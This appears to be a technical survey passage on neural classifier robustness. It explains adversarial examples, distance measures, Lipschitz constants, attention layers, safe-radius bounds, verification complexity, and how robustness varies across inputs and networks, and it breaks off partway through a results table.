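# Pointwise and global robustness of neural classifiers, and how attention models fare under each

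## Classifiers, perturbations and attention layers

A neural classifier is a trained network that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed list of classes. Its robustness is the extent to which its labels survive small changes to those inputs, whether caused by camera noise or chosen by an adversary. A classifier is pointwise robust at a given input if no change up to a stated size alters the label there. Global robustness is a condition on all pairs of nearby inputs in the input space, including untested ones. Both properties matter for attention models, which include the transformers behind current language models. Researchers have measured the robustness of these models at many individual inputs but know far less about it across the whole input space.

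### Scores, labels and margins

To a network, an input is a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a list of 784 pixel intensities, each between 0 and 1. From this list $x$ the network computes one score for each of its $C$ classes, $F_1(x), \dots, F_C(x)$, and the label is the class with the highest score:

$$f(x) = \arg\max_i F_i(x).$$

A classifier needs a convention for breaking ties between classes. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) picks the class that comes first in the numbering.

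Raw scores can be any real numbers. Many classifiers therefore end with a softmax, a function that turns scores $s_1, \dots, s_C$ into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(s)_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest of these is the classifier's confidence in its label. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so it doesn't change the label. The formula doesn't guarantee that the confidence is an accurate probability, and a network can assign high confidence to a wrong label.

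The margin is the highest score minus the second highest, which is 1 in this example. (Some authors subtract the softmax values instead, which gives 0.42 here.) When the margin is zero, two classes tie for the highest score. The inputs where this happens form the decision boundary, the surface between regions with different labels. With only two classes, a single score is enough, since it can be positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other.

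An input can have a large margin and still be close to the boundary, because the margin depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten makes the margin ten times larger but changes no labels, so the boundary stays where it was.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an ordinary input with a small perturbation added to make a classifier mislabel it. The original and altered inputs can look identical to the human eye, as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) notes. The subject began as a security question. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradient descent to lower a detector's "malicious" score for a malicious sample, while keeping the altered sample within a maximum distance of the original. They found detectors of malware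 in PDF files easy to evade. Independently, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change that gives an image a chosen wrong label, and coined the term "adversarial examples". They found such a change for every sample they tried, in every network they studied. With an average distortion of about 0.0065, they made the image classifier AlexNet label a range of pictures "ostrich". Random noise does far less damage. On MNIST, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable and accuracy at 51%, whereas tailored perturbations of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

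Searches of this kind are now called attacks. A successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation of a certain size exists, but a failed attack does not prove that none exists, since a better search might have found one.

### What counts as small

Whether a perturbation is small depends on how one measures it. If $\delta$ is the list of differences between the original input and the changed one, the L2 distance is the straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which the two inputs differ, regardless of how large each difference is.

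Which of two changes is smaller can depend on which of these distances is used. In the 784-pixel digit, brightening every pixel by 0.01 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.01, an L2 distance of $0.01 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.28$ and a Hamming distance of 784. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 on all three measures. The brightening is therefore the smaller change in L-infinity and L2 but the larger one in Hamming distance.

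A perturbation size, usually written $\varepsilon$, means little unless the distance is specified. A guarantee in one distance can be converted to another, but the converted guarantee covers fewer perturbations. On an input with $n$ numbers, the L2 distance is at least the L-infinity distance and at most $\sqrt{n}$ times as large. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so a guarantee against every L2 change up to 0.28 covers every L-infinity change only up to 0.01. The converted guarantee is weaker still for larger images.

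Biggio and colleagues argue that the distance should reflect the adversary's effort or expense in making the change. A spammer can alter only so many words before the message loses its meaning, so the distance could be the number of words changed. Some domains also have restrictions that no distance captures. For example, an attacker can add content to a PDF file but cannot feasibly remove it. Photographs have no obvious measure of the adversary's effort, and the L2 and L-infinity distances are common mainly because they are convenient to compute with.

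### How fast the scores can change

How far an input lies from the decision boundary depends on its margin and also on how quickly the scores change as the input moves. The Lipschitz constant measures the second of these. For a score function $F$ it is the smallest number $L$ such that

$$\|F(x) - F(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all inputs } x, x'.$$

The function $F(x) = 3x$ has Lipschitz constant 3. A local Lipschitz constant comes from the same inequality, applied only to pairs inside a neighbourhood of a chosen input. The function $F(x) = x^2$ has a local Lipschitz constant of 2.2 within 0.1 of the input 1, because 2.2 is its steepest slope in that interval. It has no finite Lipschitz constant over the whole real line, because its slope $2x$ grows without limit.

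The definition applies to the scores, not the labels. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant, point out that the label jumps at the boundary, so if a classifier uses more than one label, its labels cannot satisfy the inequality. The constant also depends on how distance is measured. For example, the score $3x_1 + 4x_2$ changes by at most 5 per unit of L2 distance and by at most 7 per unit of L-infinity distance.

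If every input to a linear score changes by a small amount, the score can change by that amount times the sum of the weights' sizes, which becomes large for long inputs. With 784 weights of size 0.1, changing every pixel by only 0.01 can move the score by 0.78. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that the main cause of adversarial examples is how linear the networks are. Earlier explanations had pointed to nonlinearity and overfitting.

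### Inside an attention layer

The standard attention layer comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the first transformer for machine translation. The layer takes a sequence of tokens as input. In text, a token is a word or part of a word, and the network represents each token as a vector of numbers.

The layer contains three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which stay the same for every input once training has ended. Multiplying a token's vector $x_i$ by each of them yields a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The names recall a database, in which a query that matches a key returns the value stored under it. An attention layer replaces the exact match with a graded one. To update token $i$, the layer takes the inner product of its query with the key of every token $j$ in the sequence, itself included. It divides each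 result by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, and applies a softmax across them:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}.$$

This is the same softmax that produces a classifier's confidence, here in a different job. Its outputs are the attention weights, positive numbers that sum to 1 for each $i$. The new vector for token $i$ is the weighted average of all the values, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole computation fits on one line:

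$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

This is dot-product attention. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is meant to help training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their inner product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large products push the softmax into regions where its gradients almost vanish.

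A transformer runs several of these computations in parallel. The original transformer used eight "heads" per layer, each with its own matrices, and another learned matrix combined their outputs. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, and the two steps repeat many times. Because the attention formula ignores the order of the tokens, the network also adds position information to each vector at the start.

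A convolution, the basic operation of most earlier image classifiers, also computes weighted sums over positions, but its weights depend only on the positions relative to each other. Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2019) note in *Attention Augmented Convolutional Networks* that in attention the interaction between two positions depends on the signals themselves. For example, if two tokens are the numbers 1 and 0 and all three matrices are set to 1, the first token has inner products 1 and 0, attention weights 0.73 and 0.27, and output 0.73. Doubling the first token to 2 changes the inner products to 4 and 0, the weights to 0.98 and 0.02, and the output to 1.96. If the weights had stayed fixed, as in a convolution, the output would have been 1.46. The perturbation changes both the value and the weights. In general, its effect through the weights is unbounded, and Brau and colleagues explain that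 dot-product attention therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant.

A convolution of width 3 combines each position only with its immediate neighbours, so a change at one end of a long sequence can affect the other end only after many layers. An attention layer connects all positions, so one altered token can influence every output after a single layer.

None of this settles which design is more robust. A convolution with large fixed weights can greatly amplify a small change in its input. An attention layer averages its value vectors, so a change in the attention weights alone cannot move the output outside the convex hull of those vectors.

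### Where attention layers appear

Text transformers differ mainly in which tokens may influence which. In an encoder, the design behind BERT, each token's output depends on the whole sequence. In a decoder, the design behind the GPT models, it depends only on that token and earlier ones. The attention layer enforces this by setting the inner products with later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. One can perturb text by replacing whole tokens and counting the replacements, or by shifting the vectors that represent the tokens and measuring the L2 distance. The shifted vectors need not correspond to actual words.

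Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer to images, changing it as little as they could. Their vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and maps that list to a vector, which serves as a token. A 512 by 512 pixel image cut into 16 by 16 patches gives 1,024 tokens. The network adds a learned token to the sequence and computes the class scores from that token's final vector. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried a hybrid, in which a convolutional network first processes the image and the transformer takes its tokens from the result.

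Other designs keep the convolutional network and add attention to it. Bello and colleagues ran dot-product attention alongside a convolution and joined the two outputs. This raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, from 76.4% to 77.7% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and slightly reduced the number of parameters.

Woo, Park and colleagues (2018) introduced the convolutional block attention module in *CBAM*. According to the survey *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (2021), the module computes one weight for each channel of the network's intermediate image, then uses a convolution to compute one weight for each position. It multiplies the intermediate image by these weights, which strengthens some parts and weakens others. Because the weights depend on the input, a network with this module is an attention model. However, the module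 does not compare queries with keys, so mathematical results about dot-product attention do not automatically apply to it.

An obvious way to compare the pointwise robustness of an attention model and a plain convolutional network is to measure how large a perturbation each withstands on the same image. Zhang (2022) did this with traffic signs in *Safety Evaluation of Attention Models for Image Classification Problems* and found that the more robust model can differ from image to image. The study left open how attention models compare on global robustness, which covers every input.

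## Robustness at a single input

Pointwise robustness comes in two forms, which Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, set out together. One is a yes-or-no property. A classifier $f$ is robust at the input $x$ for perturbation size $\varepsilon$ if

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon.$$

The inputs $x'$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ form a ball, which is a cube under the L-infinity distance. Bastani and colleagues used this distance and allowed each pixel to change by up to 20 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

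The other form is a quantity, the smallest perturbation size at which the property fails:

$$\rho(x) = \inf\{\varepsilon \ge 0 : f \text{ is not robust at } x \text{ for } \varepsilon\}.$$

The safe radius of an input $x$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) call it the maximum safe radius in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. They search only up to a chosen distance, and if the label doesn't change within it, they record the radius as greater than that distance.

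The safe radius of an input determines whether the classifier is robust there for every $\varepsilon$ smaller or larger than that radius. Knowing that the classifier is robust at one $\varepsilon$ shows only that the radius is at least $\varepsilon$.

### A classifier with one feature

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, give an example small enough to solve by hand. Each input is a single number. The training data has three inputs in class 0 (0, 0.3 and 0.4) and two in class 1 (0.7 and 1). From these, a standard software package learned the score

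$$s(x) = 0.93198992\,x - 0.64735516.$$

The label is 1 if the score is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The score is zero at the decision boundary, $0.64735516 / 0.93198992 \approx 0.6946$, and the safe radius of any input is its distance from that point.

| Training input | Label | Score | Safe radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.647 | 0.695 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.368 | 0.395 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.275 | 0.295 |
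| 0.7 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0054 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.285 | 0.305 |

The classifier labels all five inputs correctly, but the largest safe radius is more than a hundred times the smallest. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is robust at four of the inputs but not at the fifth, 0.7.

The same calculation works for a linear classifier with any number of inputs. Suppose the score is $w \cdot x + b$ and the label depends on its sign. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. Among perturbations of a given L2 length, the one that points along $w$ changes the score most, by its length times $\|w\|_2$. The safe radius is therefore

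$$\rho_2(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad \rho_\infty(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\sum_i |w_i|}.$$

The second formula applies to L-infinity, where every input number can change at once, each in the harmful direction. With the 784 weights of size 0.1 from the earlier example, an input with a score of 0.784 has a safe radius of 0.28 in L2 and 0.01 in L-infinity.

With more than two classes, the same formula applies to the difference between the top score and each other score, and the smallest result is the safe radius. If the inputs are bounded, as pixel values are, the nearest point on the boundary may not be a valid image. The true radius is then larger than the formula gives.

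### Constant labels and correct labels

The definition compares the classifier's labels only with each other and never mentions the true label. Three conditions are therefore easy to confuse. Writing $t(x)$ for the true label, they are, for every $x'$ in the ball around $x$:

- the classifier's label stays constant: $f(x') = f(x)$;
- the classifier's label is correct: $f(x') = t(x')$;
- the true label stays constant: $t(x') = t(x)$.

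Pointwise robustness means only that the classifier's label stays constant near the input. If the input 0 in the example really belonged to class 1, the classifier would be wrong there, but the safe radius would still be 0.695, the largest of the five. A classifier that gives every input the same label is useless, yet it has an infinite safe radius everywhere.

Brau and colleagues make the same point about certificates, which are proved lower bounds on the safe radius. If a model is confidently wrong at an input, a certificate guarantees only that the model stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Certifying correctness would require knowing the true label when the model is used, and no current method comes close to providing it. For this reason, Zhang compared models only on images that all of them classified correctly.

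Some definitions of robustness exclude a stable wrong answer. According to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024), a 2020 ISO and IEC technical report describes a robust classifier as one that correctly classifies both familiar inputs and unfamiliar ones that differ little from them. Wu and colleagues introduce an adversarial example as an input "initially classified correctly" that is misclassified after a small perturbation, but their formal definition requires only that the two labels differ.

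The true label can also change inside the ball, in which case no classifier can be both robust and correct throughout it. The five training inputs show only that the true label changes from 0 to 1 somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7. Suppose it changes at 0.5. For the input 0.4 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the ball runs from 0.2 to 0.6. The learned classifier labels all of it 0, so it is robust there but wrong between 0.5 and 0.6. A perfect classifier would switch labels at 0.5 and fail the robustness test.

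Bastani and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only perturbations that they assume are too small to change how a person would classify the input. If that assumption holds and the classifier is right at $x$, a constant label is also correct. The robustness test does not check this assumption, which is reasonable for a clear photograph and a small $\varepsilon$ but less safe for an ambiguous image, such as a handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9.

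### Bounds from above and below

Networks with several layers generally have no simple formula for the safe radius, so researchers bound it from above and below. An attack that finds a different label at distance $r$ proves that the radius is at most $r$, and a verifier that proves robustness at $\varepsilon$ shows that the radius is at least $\varepsilon$.

An upper bound can be very loose if the attack is weak, and Bastani and colleagues showed how this can mislead. They worked with networks of ReLUs, units that output $\max(0, t)$, passing on positive numbers and replacing negative ones with zero. The network is linear as long as no ReLU switches between these two states. They searched the linear region around the input for the nearest point with a different label, a problem that standard optimisation software solves quickly. The answer is still only an upper bound, because a closer point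 with a different label may lie outside the region.

They then retrained an MNIST network on adversarial examples from the earlier attack of Szegedy and colleagues. The retrained network looked more robust than the original when measured with that same attack, but not when measured with the new search. It had adapted to one search method, and its safe radii had not necessarily grown.

An upper bound can still be low enough to show that a network is too fragile for practical use. Wu and colleagues tested a network that had won a competition to classify traffic lights in dashboard-camera images. On average, changing fewer than five of the 37,632 input numbers was enough to change the label. In one image, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence.

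Proving a lower bound requires reasoning about all of the infinitely many inputs in the ball. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes how most modern verifiers do this for ReLU networks. The verifier checks whether the ball contains an input that gets a different label. It first computes a range for each unit that is certain to contain every value the unit can take in the ball. If these ranges rule out a different label, the proof is finished. Otherwise the verifier picks a ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one where the ReLU passes its input on and one where it outputs zero, which gives tighter ranges in each case. It keeps splitting until it has ruled out every case or found an actual input with a different label.

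A verifier can prove robustness, find a counterexample, or return an inconclusive answer (*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, 2025). An inconclusive answer changes neither bound. Brau and colleagues call a verifier complete if it always produces a counterexample when the classifier is not robust.

Repeated queries can narrow the interval that contains the robustness radius. If the classifier is robust at some $\varepsilon$, it is robust at every smaller one, so one can test the midpoint of the interval and keep the half that contains the radius. Ten such queries reduce an interval of length 1 to less than 0.001. The queries overlap heavily, so Elsaleh and colleagues reuse results between them. If the verifier shows that a combination of ReLU states is impossible in one ball, that combination is also impossible in any smaller ball with the same centre. This reuse made verification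 up to 1.9 times faster in their experiments.

In practice, the gap between the upper and lower bounds can remain wide. For one MNIST image of a 4, Wu and colleagues report an upper bound of 2.84 and a lower bound of 0.012 in L2 distance after a few rounds of computation. The upper bound is more than 200 times the lower one, so the network would look much more robust if only the upper bound were reported than if only the lower bound were.

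### A finite search with a guarantee

Wu and colleagues obtain their bounds by replacing the infinite set of inputs with a grid. They let each of the $n$ numbers in the original input $x$ change only in steps of size $\tau$. Any grid point with a different label is a real adversarial example, so its distance from $x$ is an upper bound.

The lower bound has to account for inputs between grid points. Every input is within a distance $h$ of its nearest grid point, where $h$ is half the diagonal of a grid cell. This distance is $\tau/2$ in L-infinity and $\tau\sqrt{n}/2$ in L2.

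Now suppose that the scores have known Lipschitz constants. If $L_a$ is the constant for the leading class and $L_b$ the constant for a rival, moving the input by one unit can shrink the gap between their scores by at most $L_a + L_b$. Let $K$ be the largest such sum. If a grid point has margin $g$ and

$$g > K h,$$

then every input within $h$ of that grid point has the same label as the grid point.

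Suppose every grid point within distance $R$ of $x$ has the same label as $x$ and passes this test. Any input within $R - h$ of $x$ has its nearest grid point within $R$ of $x$, so that input must also have the same label. The safe radius is therefore at least $R - h$, and the search examines only finitely many points.

In the one-feature example, take the input 0.4 and steps of 0.1. The nearest grid point with a different label is 0.7, so the safe radius is at most 0.3. Here $h = 0.05$. The score changes at a rate of 0.932, so a grid point passes if its score is further from zero than 0.047. Among the grid points closer than 0.3, the score is closest to zero at 0.6, where it is −0.088, so they all pass and are therefore safe. The lower bound is $0.3 - 0.05 = 0.25$, and the true radius is 0.295. Halving the step raises the lower bound to 0.275.

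Wu and colleagues also state a stronger theorem that if every grid point in the searched region passes the test, the distance to the nearest grid point with a different label overestimates the safe radius by at most $h$. For images and the L2 distance, this condition fails as soon as two neighbouring grid points have different labels. With 784 pixels, $h$ is 14 times the step size, so each neighbour lies well inside the region around the other where the label would have to stay constant. The plain lower bound still holds, because the search can stop before it gets that close to the decision boundary.

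The main obstacle is the amount of computation required, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. If each of 784 pixels can only go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are about $10^{374}$ combinations. Wu and colleagues therefore use search methods that can stop at any time and return the best bounds found so far.

The guarantee also depends on the Lipschitz constant. An overestimate preserves the guarantee but requires a finer grid than necessary, while an underestimate, or no estimate at all, removes it. For instance, if a classifier's label differs only in a strip between 0.44 and 0.46, a grid with steps of 0.1 starting at 0.4 would miss the strip. In the example above, the known constant rules out such a strip, because a score of −0.275 at 0.4 cannot rise to zero by 0.44.

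The attention models in Zhang's study have finite Lipschitz constants because pixel values are bounded, but no tool was available to bound those constants. Zhang used steps of 0.01 for the lower bounds and assumed that this was small enough, so the lower bounds are valid only if that assumption holds. The upper bounds don't depend on it, because each one comes from an actual adversarial example.

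The CLEVER score, discussed in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), uses Lipschitz continuity to estimate a lower bound on the safe radius. The survey reports that Goodfellow found the estimate could be wrong even in theoretical settings. An estimated lower bound may still help to compare networks, but it doesn't prove that any particular ball is safe.

### The cost of an exact answer

A complete verifier needs no Lipschitz constant, but it has to solve a computationally hard problem. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some input satisfies given linear constraints while the network's output satisfies others. Searching for an adversarial example in an L-infinity ball has this form. A proposed solution is easy to check, but a method that quickly found one in every case would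 also quickly solve many other search problems for which no fast method is known.

The proof translates one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three conditions to hold. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)).$$

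Each clause's result is 1 if any of its three conditions holds and 0 otherwise. The results add up to the number of clauses exactly when every clause holds. Deciding whether the network can output that total is therefore as hard as solving the original problem.

The argument had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. Network inputs can be any real numbers, so the proof needs a component that forces them to act as 0 or 1. The original component accepted every value between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with one that outputs zero only at 0 and 1. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one layer, but can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

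Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, proved that deciding whether any input violates a condition is NP-complete even for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and four units per layer, provided that there can be many layers. The Lipschitz constants in their construction grow exponentially, so a search over a grid of inputs would need an exponentially fine grid. The complementary problem, proving that every input satisfies the condition, is coNP-complete. Complete verifiers perform this task when they certify a network, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) points out.

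These results describe the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, including robustness at certain inputs. Checking every combination of ReLU states would have meant $2^{300}$ cases, but their method could ignore many of the ReLUs. Verifiers have improved considerably since then, but *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) notes that difficult cases often still can't be solved within a reasonable computing budget. Many verifiers therefore compute approximate ranges, which means they sometimes fail to prove robustness where it exists.

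## Why the safe radius changes from input to input, and how it is averaged

The safe radius at one input limits the safe radius at another only if the two inputs are close together. Suppose $x$ and $x'$ have the same label, and let $z$ be the nearest input to $x$ with a different label. The direct path from $x'$ to $z$ is no longer than the path through $x$, so $\rho(x') \le \|x' - x\| + \rho(x)$. The same argument works with $x$ and $x'$ swapped. If instead $x$ and $x'$ have different labels, both radii lie between 0 and $\|x - x'\|$. In either case,

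$$|\rho(x) - \rho(x')| \le \|x - x'\|.$$

If an input has a safe radius of 0.3, every input 0.1 away has a radius of at least 0.2. The radius implies nothing about inputs more than 0.3 away. Two MNIST digits are usually almost 1 apart in L-infinity, because some pixel is white in one and black in the other. Safe radii on MNIST are usually much smaller than that, so the radius at one digit implies nothing about the radius at another.

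### Every classifier has fragile inputs

If a classifier gives different labels to two images a distance $d$ apart, the image halfway between them has a different label from at least one of them. These two images are $d/2$ apart, and the same step can be repeated on them. After $k$ steps, the two images are $d/2^k$ apart and still have different labels, so each has a safe radius of at most $d/2^k$. If $d$ is 10, twenty steps bring the radius below 0.00001.

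Any classifier that uses at least two labels on such a space therefore has inputs with arbitrarily small safe radii, however it is trained. The argument extends to any connected space. If every input had a positive radius, the inputs with each label would form an open region, and a connected space cannot be divided into two or more separate open regions.

For text measured by Hamming distance, the halving cannot continue forever, but replacing one token at a time can still turn one sentence into another. If the two sentences have different labels, the label changes at some step, so at least one sentence along the way has a safe radius of 1, the smallest possible.

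The safe radius also varies among inputs away from the boundary. Brau and colleagues note that the L2 distance to the boundary has a slope of exactly 1 at almost every input. Moving straight towards the boundary therefore reduces the safe radius by the full distance moved, so the radius cannot stay constant at a positive value throughout any region, however small.

### Margin and slope

The margin and its slope give a first estimate of the radius at a particular input. If $M(x)$ is the margin at $x$, then for a small perturbation $\delta$,

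$$M(x + \delta) \approx M(x) + \nabla M(x) \cdot \delta,$$

where the gradient $\nabla M(x)$ lists how quickly the margin changes with each input number. The smallest perturbation that reduces the margin to zero has a size of about

$$\rho_2(x) \approx \frac{M(x)}{\|\nabla M(x)\|_2}, \qquad \rho_\infty(x) \approx \frac{M(x)}{\|\nabla M(x)\|_1},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. For a linear classifier, these are the exact formulas given earlier. In the one-feature example the slope was the same everywhere, so the inputs differed only in margin. In a deep network the slope also differs from input to input, and it can change on the way to the boundary, which makes the formulas estimates.

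Brau and colleagues illustrate this with an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. ResNet-56, a convolutional network, gives the image a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07, an average drop of about 146 per unit of distance. They compare this with a network whose scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Its margin can fall by at most $\sqrt{2}$ per unit, so its certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image corresponds to a margin of about 0.34. Its safe radius is at least three times that of ResNet-56, even though its margin is 30 times smaller.

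### How much measured radii vary

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) measured how safe radii vary across MNIST digits. They used 12 fully connected ReLU networks and the first 100 training and 100 test images, excluding any image that a network misclassified. For each remaining image, they searched for the critical epsilon, the largest tested L-infinity perturbation size at which a complete verifier could prove that the label stays correct. The tested sizes ran from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. Each critical epsilon is therefore a lower bound on the safe radius, usually within 0.002 of it, though time or memory limits left a wider gap in 2.6% of cases.

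On the test images, the mean critical epsilon ranged from 0.027 to 0.068 across the networks, while the lowest value for any image ranged from 0.001 to 0.011. Five of the networks show the pattern:

| Network | Test accuracy | Lowest critical epsilon | Mean critical epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| net | 99.6% | 0.005 | 0.038 |
| net_256x4 | 99.0% | 0.011 | 0.067 |
| relu_9_200 | 95.6% | 0.003 | 0.067 |
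| relu_4_1024 | 94.1% | 0.003 | 0.068 |
| nn | 75.7% | 0.001 | 0.027 |

The most accurate of these networks has a mean slightly more than half that of relu_4_1024, which misclassifies many more unperturbed digits. For each network, the mean is 6 to 27 times the lowest value.

An image's fragility depends partly on the image and partly on the network, so an image that is fragile for one network may be robust for another. Bosman and colleagues ranked the same images by critical epsilon for different networks, then compared the rankings for pairs of networks. The average rank correlation was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For individual pairs it ranged from 0.13 to 0.82.

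Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed inputs found by an attack, raises the average critical epsilon much more reliably than the minimum. For relu_4_1024, one version raised the mean from about 0.07 to 0.29, but the value for the least robust test image was still only 0.007. The verifier's bounds were looser for about a third of the test images in this case, so some of the true radii may be larger.

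If radii followed a known distribution, a small sample might be enough to predict the rest. Bosman and colleagues found that a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of large values, was consistent with the data for 11 of the 12 networks. An earlier study, *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020), tested approximate radii against a normal distribution and found it consistent for 25 networks but not for 9. Passing such a test does not confirm that the radii follow the distribution. When Bosman and colleagues used 400 images instead of 100, their test rejected the log-normal distribution too. They attribute this to the test's strictness with large, discretised samples. A log-normal curve may describe typical images well, but that is weak support for using it to predict how many images have very small radii.

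Radii also differ between classes. In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, Bosman, Münz and colleagues measured critical epsilons for three MNIST networks on 100 training and 100 test images of each digit. The distributions differed significantly between digits within the same network, and for the digits 2 and 6 they also differed between networks. The wrong label that the perturbation had to produce mattered too, with images of a 9 easier to turn into some digits than others. An average over all classes can therefore hide a fragile class, which matters when some mistakes are more dangerous than others. In the study's example, mistaking a 130 km/h speed limit sign for a stop sign is far more dangerous than mistaking it for a 120 km/h sign.

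The random training seed also affects certified robustness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds. They stopped training each network once its test accuracy reached 99.4%, then tried to verify all ten on the same 100 test images. Across the networks, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At a perturbation size of 0.007, the share of images certified robust averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points.

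Part of that spread comes from the choice of perturbation size. The average share certified fell from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. Over that range, a shift of 0.001 in a network's typical radius changes the share certified by about 30 points. The verifier also had five minutes per image, and an unfinished proof counted as a failure, so some of these networks may have been harder to verify without being less robust. On a second task, detecting frost in images of Mars, the standard deviation was smaller, between 4.9 and 11.8 points.

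The variation is still large compared with the gains researchers report. Le and Cao looked at 11 papers on certified robustness, whose largest improvements ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 percentage points. None of the papers reported confidence intervals.

### Robust accuracy and robustness curves

The most common summary of all these radii is robust accuracy. If $(X, Y)$ is an input and its true label, drawn at random from a data distribution $D$, then

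$$\mathrm{Acc}(f, \varepsilon) = P_{(X,Y) \sim D}\big(f(X) = Y \text{ and } f \text{ is robust at } X \text{ for } \varepsilon\big).$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$, robust accuracy is ordinary accuracy. Unlike pointwise robustness, it requires the predicted label to be correct as well as constant within distance $\varepsilon$ of the input. Researchers estimate it on a test set, where proofs give a lower bound, called certified robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper bound. Some researchers leave out inputs that the classifier gets wrong even without a perturbation, which raises the figure.

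Robust accuracy at a single $\varepsilon$ doesn't show how far each input's radius lies above or below $\varepsilon$. Suppose classifiers A and B both label every input correctly. Half the inputs have a radius of 0.01 under A and the other half have a radius of 0.3, while every input has a radius of 0.15 under B. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, A has a robust accuracy of 50% and B has 100%. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, A still has 50% but B has 0%.

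Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, recommend plotting the whole range. Their robustness curve shows, for each $\varepsilon$, the probability that some input within $\varepsilon$ of $X$ receives a label other than $Y$:

$$R(\varepsilon) = P_{(X,Y) \sim D}\big(\exists x' : \|x' - X\| \le \varepsilon \text{ and } f(x') \ne Y\big) = 1 - \mathrm{Acc}(f, \varepsilon).$$

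The curve starts at the ordinary error rate and can only rise. Risse and colleagues estimated it for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 by using attacks and measuring perturbations in L-infinity distance. The table gives the error rates they found at three common perturbation sizes. KW trains with a robust loss, and the two MMR methods push the decision boundary away from the training data.

| Training method | Error at 1/255 | Error at 4/255 | Error at 8/255 |
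|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60% | 99% | 100% |
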